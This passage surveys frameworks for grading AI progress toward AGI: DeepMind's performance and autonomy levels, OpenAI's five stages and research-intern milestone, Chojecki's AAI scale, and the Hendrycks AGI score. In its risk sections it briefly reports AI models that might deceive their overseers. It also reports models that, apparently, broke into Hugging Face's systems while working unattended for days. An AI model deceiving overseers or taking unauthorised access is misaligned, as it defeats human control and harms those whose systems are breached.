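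| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (the authors' name for this cell is "artificial superintelligence") |

Google DeepMind originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso" and now prefers "Exceptional", which it considers a better description. The criterion is the same, and many other papers still use the old name.

The scale compares AI first with unskilled humans, then with skilled adults, and finally with everyone. The first change of reference group leaves a gap between Levels 1 and 2. A program that reads chest X-rays better than 40% of radiologists is far more than "somewhat better" than an unskilled person but worse than the median radiologist, so strictly it fits neither level. In practice it would have to be Level 1, along with a program that barely outperforms an unskilled person.

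The steps also differ in size. If skill at a task follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median, and the 99th is about 2.3. The best of a thousand practitioners is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million about 4.9. So Level 5 gets harder to reach as more people take up a task, even if the task stays the same. If only fifty people in the world can do something, the top two levels merge, because beating 99% of them means beating all fifty.

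At Level 5, "Levels of AGI" also counts abilities that no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. Any system that can do these things outperforms 100% of humans, so a superintelligence might have a wider range of abilities than systems at lower levels. Level 5 has no upper limit, so a system that narrowly beats the best person gets the same grade as one that is far ahead. Other researchers have proposed further grades for this reason.

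### How many tasks are "most"?

A general system's level is the highest one it meets on most tasks. A Competent AGI must perform at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, though it may be Superhuman at a few. "Levels of AGI" therefore rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging. They wrote short essays and simple programs at a Competent level, but were still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy.

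If $S(\ell)$ is the share of tasks on which a system reaches level $\ell$ or higher, and $q$ is the share that counts as "most", the rule is:

$$L = \max\{\ell : S(\ell) \ge q\}$$

An invented system with these results shows how much depends on $q$:

| Task | Level reached |
|---|---|
| Translating between twenty languages | 5 |
| Competition mathematics | 5 |
| Writing short programs | 4 |
| Answering questions about medical guidelines | 4 |
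| Summarising court judgments | 3 |
| Editing essays | 3 |
| Planning a conference on a budget | 2 |
| Teaching a child fractions | 2 |
| Learning an office's procedures over a month | 1 |
| Noticing that a caller is a con artist | Below 1 |

If a rating requires reaching that level on six of the ten tasks, the system is Expert, because it reaches Level 3 or higher on six. If it requires seven or eight, the system is Competent, and if it requires nine, the system is Emerging. If it requires all ten, the system has no level, because it is worse than an unskilled person at spotting a con artist.

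Morris and colleagues don't settle on what share of tasks a system must perform to reach a level. They write of "most" tasks and of "the majority" of a benchmark, but they also expect the share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. Elsewhere they write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. Read strictly, this would require the system to do every task that people typically can.

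"Levels of AGI" gives 90% as an example of a possible rule but does not prescribe one. Under that rule, the invented system is Emerging, like the chatbots of 2023, although it beats everyone alive at two of the tasks. Raising its six best results to Level 5 would not change its grade, but raising "learning an office's procedures" from Level 1 to Level 2 would make it Competent. This is sensible for an employer who wants to rely on the system for whatever comes up, but the grade leaves out nearly everything that matters to someone worried about what the system could do in its strongest fields.

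The grade also depends on how the tasks are divided. Suppose "most" means at least two thirds, and a system reaches Level 3 (Expert) on six of ten tasks, or 60%, so it is graded Competent. One of those six is competition mathematics. If a tester splits it into algebra, geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and the system is Superhuman at each, it now reaches Level 3 on nine of thirteen tasks, or 69%. Its grade rises to Expert, although it hasn't improved at anything. Splitting a task the system does badly, such as the one involving con artists, could lower its grade instead.

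### Generality in degrees

The two columns of the grid raise a related problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the grid a valuable starting point, but object that generality comes in degrees and isn't a binary property. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind too.) They want to know how general a system is in order to forecast its effects, because a narrow system is unlikely to cause trouble across many sectors at once, while a general one may carry risks from one sector to another. They propose five grades and a null value:

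| Grade | Range | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No ability in any domain | |
| G.1 | One task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's cars |
| G.3 | Several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | |

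The objection is a fairer criticism of the columns than of the definition behind them, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower. The new grades separate systems that the grid groups together. AlphaGo and a Waymo car both count as narrow in DeepMind's terms, although AlphaGo can only play Go and the car has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules.

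But unlike the grid, the new grades have no percentile or reference group for success. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say only that an agent at G.4 can "successfully operate" across the majority of domains. That share depends on how domains are counted, just as the share of tasks did, since law could be one domain or twenty. G.3 is also wide enough to include both a 2022 chatbot and a later model that can operate a computer, though the two researchers distinguish them on their other scales, which cover autonomy, goal complexity and "efficacy" (how much an agent can affect its surroundings).

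*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) adds a "Broad" column between narrow and general and sets numerical thresholds for its stages. A system enters the first stage when it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults in one domain and is at least as good as an unskilled person at nearly everything else. The second stage requires competence at about 20% of everyday tasks, and the third requires the 90th percentile at about 90% of tasks.

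The 20% comes from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb by which a fifth of the skills should cover nearly four fifths of situations. Zhang and colleagues don't measure whether that holds for cognitive tasks. Their third stage is also hard to distinguish from DeepMind's Expert AGI, which they treat as a further stage. A system at the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks would already be Expert under almost any reading of "most".

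A simpler fix would be to publish $S(\ell)$ itself. The invented system reaches at least Level 1 on 90% of its tasks, at least Level 2 on 80%, at least Level 3 on 60%, at least Level 4 on 40%, and Level 5 on 20%. Readers could then apply whatever share they thought right. Morris and colleagues suggest something similar, that a new model's documentation should set out its mixture of levels. Publishing the percentages wouldn't help with the splitting of tasks, because they depend on the task list just as much as the single grade does.

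### Compared with whom?

"Levels of AGI" bases its percentiles only on adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction becomes important when the same rule is used to grade a person.

Suppose a cardiologist has 30 skills from a list of 1,000 specialised ones, which range from reading heart scans to drafting leases. If she is a typical practitioner of each, she beats the median on about 15, or 1.5% of the list. At the other 970 she performs like an unskilled human, which is Level 1, or Emerging. Even someone who was the best in the world at 100 of the skills would beat the median on only 10% of the list. Every human would therefore be graded Emerging overall, as ChatGPT was in 2023, and nobody would be Competent or Expert.

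People have a better chance if the tasks are everyday ones. Nearly all adults can hold a conversation, plan a journey or retell a story, so the comparison group of skilled adults includes nearly everyone, and about half of them are above the median on each task. Suppose there are ten such tasks and performance on each is independent of the others. About 38% of adults would then beat the median on at least six tasks, and about 1% on at least nine. About one adult in 110 million would reach the 90th percentile on at least nine. But people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true shares are probably higher. Even if the abilities were perfectly correlated, only one adult in ten would be Expert.

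So the same criterion can describe a fairly ordinary person or nobody at all, depending on the list of tasks. "Levels of AGI" describes Competent AGI as the best match for many earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's. That seems right for everyday tasks. But on the list of specialised skills, a Competent AGI would resemble a city's workforce more than any one person, which is more demanding than Legg's "tasks that people can typically do" suggests.

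Morris and colleagues note that individual people are generally intelligent even though they perform unevenly, and argue from this that the required share should be slightly below 100%. Ruth's 1.5% suggests that the same reasoning supports a much lower share.

Skilled adults are still usually the right reference group for deciding whether to rely on an AI system. Someone with chest pain is choosing between the system and a doctor, so knowing how it compares with a random adult doesn't help. But skilled adults are probably the wrong group for judging whether a system is about as intelligent as a person, which was the concern of the forum writer who objected to definitions of AGI that exclude most humans.

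Grades also depend on who counts as skilled. A hypothetical coding system that beats 60% of everyone who can write a working program, but only 20% of professional programmers, would be Competent against the first group and Emerging against the second. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, even though the paper's own criterion calls for a comparison with people who have learned to draw.

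"Levels of AGI" adds that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that get the best out of it. It's unclear which grade should stand, because the paper's fourth principle favours potential, but the paper also says benchmarks should approximate how systems perform in use.

*Levels of AGI* leaves open whether the people in the human baseline should have tools, including ones that use AI, and suggests that the answer may depend on the task. Its example is a self-driving car, whose safety might be judged against that of a driver with modern driver assistance, since that is the realistic alternative. The choice could come to matter a lot. If every accountant works with AI, the median accountant improves whenever AI does, and a system whose abilities stayed the same could drop a level.

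### The missing benchmark

"Levels of AGI" lists three questions that anyone applying the levels has to answer: which tasks make up the test, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks are compulsory. If learning on the job were compulsory, the invented system would be graded Emerging even under a six-in-ten rule.

The DeepMind researchers offer no benchmark, because they think developing one is too complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. They think a benchmark should cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social understanding, creativity and learning. Some tasks should be open-ended, even if the results need human judgement rather than a computed score. Since nobody can list everything a general system might do, it should be a "living benchmark", with an agreed way of adding new tasks.

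"Levels of AGI" treats a system as having reached a level for practical purposes if it passes most of the test, including tasks that testers have newly added. The system could always fail some other task, but at some point the remaining failures would be too odd to matter. This is plausible if the testers try hard to find weaknesses, but a company that added the tasks for its own system would have a strong incentive not to.

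"Levels of AGI" also leans towards testing dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in a sealed-off environment. Most such skills have good uses as well as bad ones. The paper acknowledges that a public test of a dangerous skill gives malicious people something to optimise for.

Until such a benchmark exists, a grade on this scale is an informed judgement, and "Levels of AGI" describes its own grades as approximate. In 2026, Google DeepMind returned to the problem of measurement with a framework of separate cognitive abilities.

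### Autonomy and risk

A highly capable system doesn't have to work alone. The authors therefore have a second scale, for how people and AI divide a task. For each of its levels they predict which capability is likely to make it workable, and which new risks come with it:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Likely to need | Risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Nothing | None beyond existing ones |
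| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when someone asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
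| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline in people's sense of being exceptional |
| 5: Agent | The AI works on its own | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

("Expert" is the name of both an autonomy level and a performance level, and the two are easy to confuse.)

Someone who asks a language model to summarise a set of documents is using it as a consultant, and a chess player who trains by playing against a program and analysing the games with it is using it as a collaborator. *Levels of AGI* describes capability as "unlocking" a level of autonomy, which people can still choose not to use. For example, an examiner may want a learner to drive a car with no automation, even once fully self-driving cars are common.

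Narrow systems generally need a higher performance level than general ones to unlock the same autonomy. An AI consultant probably requires Expert performance if it is narrow, but only Emerging performance if it is general. According to "Levels of AGI", this is because general systems are uneven, so one that is Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at the task it is given. But this makes a system's overall grade a poor guide to how much autonomy it can handle, and its level on the task at hand would be more useful.

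"Levels of AGI" also links risks to its performance levels. Below Expert AGI, it predicts that most harm will come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. At the Expert level, it predicts economic disruption and job losses, but fewer simple mistakes. It places most concerns about human extinction at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system might deceive the people in charge of it to pursue a badly specified goal. The paper calls for a fuller analysis of the predicted risks at each level.

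"Levels of AGI" warns that a system that becomes strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning might be dangerous. An overall grade would hide this danger, because such a system could be Emerging at most tasks. For safety, it makes more sense to grade dangerous abilities one at a time.

### Grades that trigger duties

AI companies already grade their models, and they attach duties to the grades. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets a High threshold for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical threshold for models that could open up new ones. Both require safeguards, with stronger ones at Critical. The thresholds are defined by what a model can do instead of by percentiles. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to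 OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra became the first model at that level in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework by then. Anthropic's scheme has changed more. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, its AI Safety Levels were originally sets of protections that a model needed once it reached a given capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February 2026 with one built around published safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. The new policy keeps some capability thresholds, such as AI doubling the pace of AI progress. But in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin charges that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or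 stop. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

When a grade requires safeguards, people can disagree about when the requirement applies. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had skipped required safeguards against misalignment after its model GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that those safeguards apply only when High cyber capability is combined with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Later models, involved in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, reportedly operated on their own for days.

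OpenAI's reply resembles DeepMind's view that risk depends on autonomy as well as capability. That view is reasonable, but it lets the company dispute two thresholds instead of one. The Hugging Face case also fits DeepMind's autonomy scale badly. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at their highest autonomy level behaves as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. Models that break into another company's systems don't meet that description, however long they run unattended. Yet misalignment appears in the table only at that level, even though people may let a system work alone before it is fit to do so.

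Percentiles of human performance would be of little use for setting developers' duties that apply only once AI surpasses humans. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going further. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text and can be calculated without comparing the model with people.

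## OpenAI's five stages and other scales of autonomy

OpenAI showed its staff a five-stage scale for tracking its progress towards AGI at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI had not yet released the scale to the public, so outsiders had to rely on two versions. One was an internal document that Bloomberg reproduced, whose wording appears in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). The other was Bloomberg's own article, which TechCentral republished.

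| Level | Name | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
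| 5 | Organisations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | The same |

The two versions differ a lot at Levels 3 and 4. A program that books a restaurant table takes an action, but it doesn't spend several days on the task. A program that suggests which chemicals to test aids in invention, though a chemist may still do the inventing.

An OpenAI spokesman confirmed that executives had told employees at the meeting that the company was at Level 1 and on the cusp of Level 2. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the leadership had also demonstrated a research project with GPT-4 that OpenAI thought showed some human-like reasoning. The spokesman did not confirm this, saying only that OpenAI is always testing new capabilities internally. OpenAI's senior leaders had drawn up the levels, which they regarded as a work in progress, and planned to ask employees, investors and the board for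 comments.

Two months later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports that Sam Altman placed o1 at the beginning of Level 2. In another public talk, Altman said that OpenAI was trying to stop talking about AGI because the word had become overloaded, which was why it had the levels. But the levels don't mark where AGI begins. Goldman asked whether it would arrive at Level 4, Level 5, or some Level 6 that OpenAI hadn't listed.

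### Uses instead of percentiles

Most of the stages describe a use for AI without specifying how well the AI has to perform. Suppose two assistants can each spend three days organising an office move, but one gets it right 95% of the time and the other 30%. Both are agents, so both are at Level 3, whereas a scale of performance would put them far apart.

Only Level 2 of OpenAI's scale specifies a reference group, people with doctorates. Even for that level, Axios doubted that "human-level problem solving" would be any easier to specify than AGI. Level 5 doesn't specify the kind of organisation, which could be a corner shop or a drug company.

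The stages are also only partly a scale of autonomy. Level 3, in Bloomberg's version, specifies how long a system can work for its user. Levels 4 and 5 don't specify how much supervision is allowed, so an innovator could need a scientist to check every step. Google DeepMind's separate autonomy levels are more consistent, since each one describes how people and AI divide the work. Axios noted that none of OpenAI's stages covers AI that acts on its own initiative. Level 3 would include both an agent that spends three days on its assignment and one that spends three days breaking into another company's computers.

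### Manheim's two objections

David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, objected soon after Bloomberg's report that the five stages were not really levels. He said the higher ones seem to go beyond human-level AI. By the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, an AI that has ideas no human has had could be a superintelligence, and so could an AI organisation that combines many smaller intelligences. Manheim allowed that OpenAI might only mean systems as capable as human inventors and organisations. But in that case, he argued, the five descriptions are different applications of AI or different paths it could take, and numbering them is confused.

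Level 4 doesn't have to mean superintelligence, since people have new ideas all the time without being superintelligent. But it is hard to say what increases from one stage to the next. Taken literally, the scale places AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at Level 4 because it aids in invention, even though it can't hold a conversation and so hasn't reached Level 1.

Manheim also objected to the order of the levels. They can track progress only if systems reach them in sequence, and he saw no reason to expect that. Plenty of people work independently for days at a time but can't solve doctorate-level problems. Grocery shops, taxi companies and factories often run without employing anyone with a PhD. He thought the next big model might do the work of an organisation without being able to innovate, or might innovate without being able to work alone for several days.

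Altman gave a reason for the order in September 2024, when he said that Level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself*, agents would then lead to systems that innovate. The first step is plausible, since an agent that works for days has to figure out what to do when something goes wrong. Manheim's examples show that this doesn't require a doctorate, but a taxi company's staff still do a lot of ordinary reasoning.

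### What happened between 2024 and 2026

The first step went roughly as Altman predicted. The o1 preview came out in September 2024, and agents later became everyday tools at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

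The step from agents to innovators is much less clear. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into the phases of AI research, from deciding what to study to communicating results, and found that work in every phase grew between January and August. So the agents were already aiding in invention, which is how OpenAI's document describes Level 4. Yet over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents couldn't reliably finish a day's work on their own, and Bloomberg's version of Level 3 calls for several days.

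Whether the levels were reached in order depends on which of two phrasings one picks, so the sequence isn't much use for tracking progress. Agents came first if Level 3 only requires taking actions and Level 4 requires coming up with innovations unaided. The episode also supports Manheim's first objection, because a research agent is an agent used for research.

All this is one company's account of its own staff, and OpenAI chose what to build and when, so the record doesn't prove that reasoning had to come before agents. Manheim claimed only that nothing guaranteed this order, which the record doesn't contradict.

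### The automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* discusses agents, invention and the work of an organisation but never mentions the five stages. The company doesn't seem to have announced that it has dropped them, but it now describes its progress in other terms. These include recursive self-improvement, which Willison (2026) suspects is OpenAI's "new AGI", and two milestones for automating research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the milestones to October 2025, when Altman predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

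On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first milestone "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could also set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. These two milestones form a better scale of autonomy than the five stages because the job stays the same while human direction decreases, and a system that can choose its own questions can presumably also answer questions that people give it.

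It is less clear how OpenAI decided that it had an intern. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI gave no pass mark. Much of its evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents, which is a poor measure of what the agents achieve. For every eight-hour day a person works, OpenAI's agents run for the equivalent of 3.1 such days. This figure measures running time, which Kahn presents as three days of research output, but an agent can run all night without producing anything of value.

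The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, left out uncertain cases, and found that success generally rose from January to July. But the definition mentions tasks of a few days, and the longest tasks for which OpenAI discusses the need for human help are four to eight hours. The frequent interventions are consistent with the claim, since an intern works under direction. They would be evidence against calling the agents AI researchers, and people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

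OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and is fairly open about their weaknesses. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown. The intern claim may well be true, but nobody outside OpenAI has enough information to check it.

### A scale with numbers

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to replace descriptions like these with numerical conditions. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki's levels run from AAI-0 to AAI-5, where AAI stands for "autonomous AI":

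| Level | Name | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AAI-0 | Fixed automation | Follows scripts and fails when the software around it changes slightly |
| AAI-1 | Agentic language model | Uses at least three tools, with 60% success under mild changes |
| AAI-2 | Self-improving AI | Improves for seven days in one domain and copes with changes for seven days without human repairs |
| AAI-3 | "Baby AGI" | Improves in several domains and adds a new kind of tool by itself |
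| AAI-4 | Full AGI | Matches human professionals across all families of tasks, at a competitive cost |
| AAI-5 | Superintelligence | Outperforms teams of experts across all families of tasks |

A system gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory and self-revision. A weighted geometric mean combines them into one index:

$$C = \left(\prod_x x^{w_x}\right)^{1/\sum_x w_x}$$

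Here $x$ is the score on an axis and $w_x$ is its weight. To reach a level, a system also has to pass separate tests, including one called "maintenance closure". At AAI-2, the system must keep at least 80% of its starting index for seven days, without anyone repairing it, while testers change interfaces and update software libraries.

Another condition uses the self-improvement coefficient, the gain in the index per unit of resources $R$ that the agent spends:

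$$\kappa = \frac{dC}{dR}$$

If an agent spends $1,000 on improving itself and its index rises from 0.50 to 0.53, then $\kappa$ is 0.00003 per dollar. AAI-2 requires $\kappa$ to be positive for a week in at least one domain. AAI-3 requires it to reach a threshold, $\kappa^*$, in several domains.

AAI-3 also requires "expansion closure", which means the agent has to find, install and use a new kind of tool, do significantly better on tasks that need it, and lose the gain when testers disable the tool. The last requirement is the best idea in the scheme because it checks what caused the improvement. OpenAI's record number of experiments could be due to agents or to extra computing power, and a comparison with the agents switched off would help separate the two effects.

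Other conditions measure the wrong thing. The autonomy score counts how many actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a cap. If the cap is 100, an agent that finishes a job in 20 actions has a raw score of 0.2, and one that takes 80 actions to finish the same job has 0.8. AAI-5 requires a statistically significant lead over human experts, for example two standard errors, but not a large one. If the average lead is 0.01 and it varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lead is one standard error on 100 tasks and two on 400, so the same system could qualify as superintelligent just because the test is longer.

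Chojecki also offers a proof that an AAI-3 system will eventually reach AAI-5 under certain conditions. One is that every score below its threshold keeps rising at or above some fixed rate, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Another, as stated, would make $\kappa$ infinite after a finite amount of spending.

Nobody appears to have graded a real system on this scale. Chojecki leaves the benchmark to future papers and illustrates the scoring with invented numbers that don't fit the formula. The formula is a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, but his example of an agentic language model scores 0 for self-revision and still gets an index of 0.40.

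He also doesn't explain why he chose these cut-offs, such as why baby AGI should need 0.7 for planning instead of 0.6 or 0.8. He calls them defaults, which particular fields may tighten. He sets no value for $\kappa^*$, leaving it to be published before each round of assessment. Whether a system meets even the fixed cut-offs depends partly on the testers' choices, because they convert each raw result into a score by comparing it with a lower anchor, such as a well-tuned language model, and an upper one, such as a team of experts. Suppose a system's raw planning result is 0.60 and the lower anchor is 0.25. With an upper anchor of 0.75, its score is 0.70, just enough for baby AGI. If the testers recruit a better team and the upper anchor rises to 0.95, the score falls to 0.50 and the system fails.

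## Scores and profiles across separate abilities

Chojecki's index combines ten axes into one number, so someone who sees only the index can't tell which abilities are weak. Other researchers grade each ability separately and publish all the results. A group led from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, also adds the results into a total score. Google DeepMind and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, present the results as a profile without adding them up.

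### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient at thinking as a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and Kevin McGrew, who specialises in intelligence testing. The paper divides the definition into ten domains and scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

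The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests that the same people do well on. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One of McGrew's lists has sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made their ten domains from the rest.

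*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, counts it as an advantage that psychologists had already specified this structure. A company whose model lacks long-term memory can't quietly drop that ability from the list. But the theory doesn't specify how to adapt the tests to machines or how much each domain should count. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all ten equally to reward breadth.

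Each domain is worth 10 points:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
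| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a system must be able to do instead of supplying a fixed dataset of tasks. Anyone can check a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise a model's score by training it on the answers. It also leaves a lot to the grader's judgment, and the researchers accept that different people may give the same system different scores.

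GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Its scores also vary within domains. In retrieval, it gets 4 of the 6 points for fluency (producing ideas and words quickly) and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations. One test question is about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never happened. In reasoning, GPT-5 gets full marks for deduction and planning but none for adaptation, the sorting task in the table.

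No model after GPT-5 seems to have an official score. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In their October 2025 paper, they wrote that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

GPT-5's total score of 57% doesn't measure how far it is from AGI. It scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and fewer than one and a half more gains of that size would bring the total to 100%. But none of the 30 points came from memory storage, retrieval or speed, which together account for 23 of the 43 points still missing, so the trend in the total is a poor guide to when models will gain those 23 points.

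A score of 100% is a higher standard than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. Most graduates would probably lose points on calculus, rhythm or remembering a shopping list.

Once a system has full marks in a domain, further improvement doesn't raise its score. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, so its score there would be the same if it regularly proved new theorems. The profile therefore shows where a system falls short of people, but not where it exceeds them. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and give no score for it.

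### Ten faculties and a human sample

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Shane Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, published Google DeepMind's framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They object that existing tests, including the AGI score, don't cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues use the AGI score to judge whether a system can do what a well-educated adult can, but they don't require anyone to give the same test to a sample of adults.

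The framework has eight basic faculties:

- **Perception** takes in images, sound and text.
- **Generation** produces speech, text and actions.
- **Attention** selects what to focus on.
- **Learning** acquires new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory** keeps them.
- **Reasoning** draws valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition** monitors and controls the system's own thinking.
- **Executive functions** include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking.

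Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They admit that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice.

DeepMind's researchers use a list that differs from the CHC one in ways that affect a grade. Speed is one of ten domains in the AGI score, but the researchers want to measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Leaving it out would raise GPT-5's AGI score from 57% to 60%. The researchers don't count creativity as a faculty because people disagree about what makes new work good, though they test some of the processes behind it.

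To grade a system, testers would first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has seen them in training, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Testers would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty.

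The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the same people would take every test. DeepMind's earlier percentile levels instead compare a system with adults skilled at each task, so the reference group changes from one task to the next. Using one group makes the profile easier to interpret, but the profile no longer shows whether a system is better than a specialist.

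Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately but not necessarily of whole people, since a person who is below the median at reasoning may be well above it at social cognition. If the ten faculties were independent, a system exactly at the median on each would match only about one person in a thousand on all ten. Correlations between abilities would raise that share, but only a perfect correlation would bring it to half.

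The problem largely disappears near the top. If a system is at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, at most 1% of people beat it on each one. Even if a different group of people beat it on each faculty, those groups would add up to at most 10% of the sample, so the system would match or beat at least 90% of people on all ten.

DeepMind's profile also can't measure performance above the human range, because no system can outperform more than 100% of the sample. The researchers considered requiring a system to match the best person on every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They added that even a highly representative sample probably misses the limits of human ability, so a perfect profile would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it.

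There appear to be no results for real systems yet. The paper presents three hypothetical profiles and reports large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data scientists, to build the missing tests.

### Notes, search engines and other workarounds

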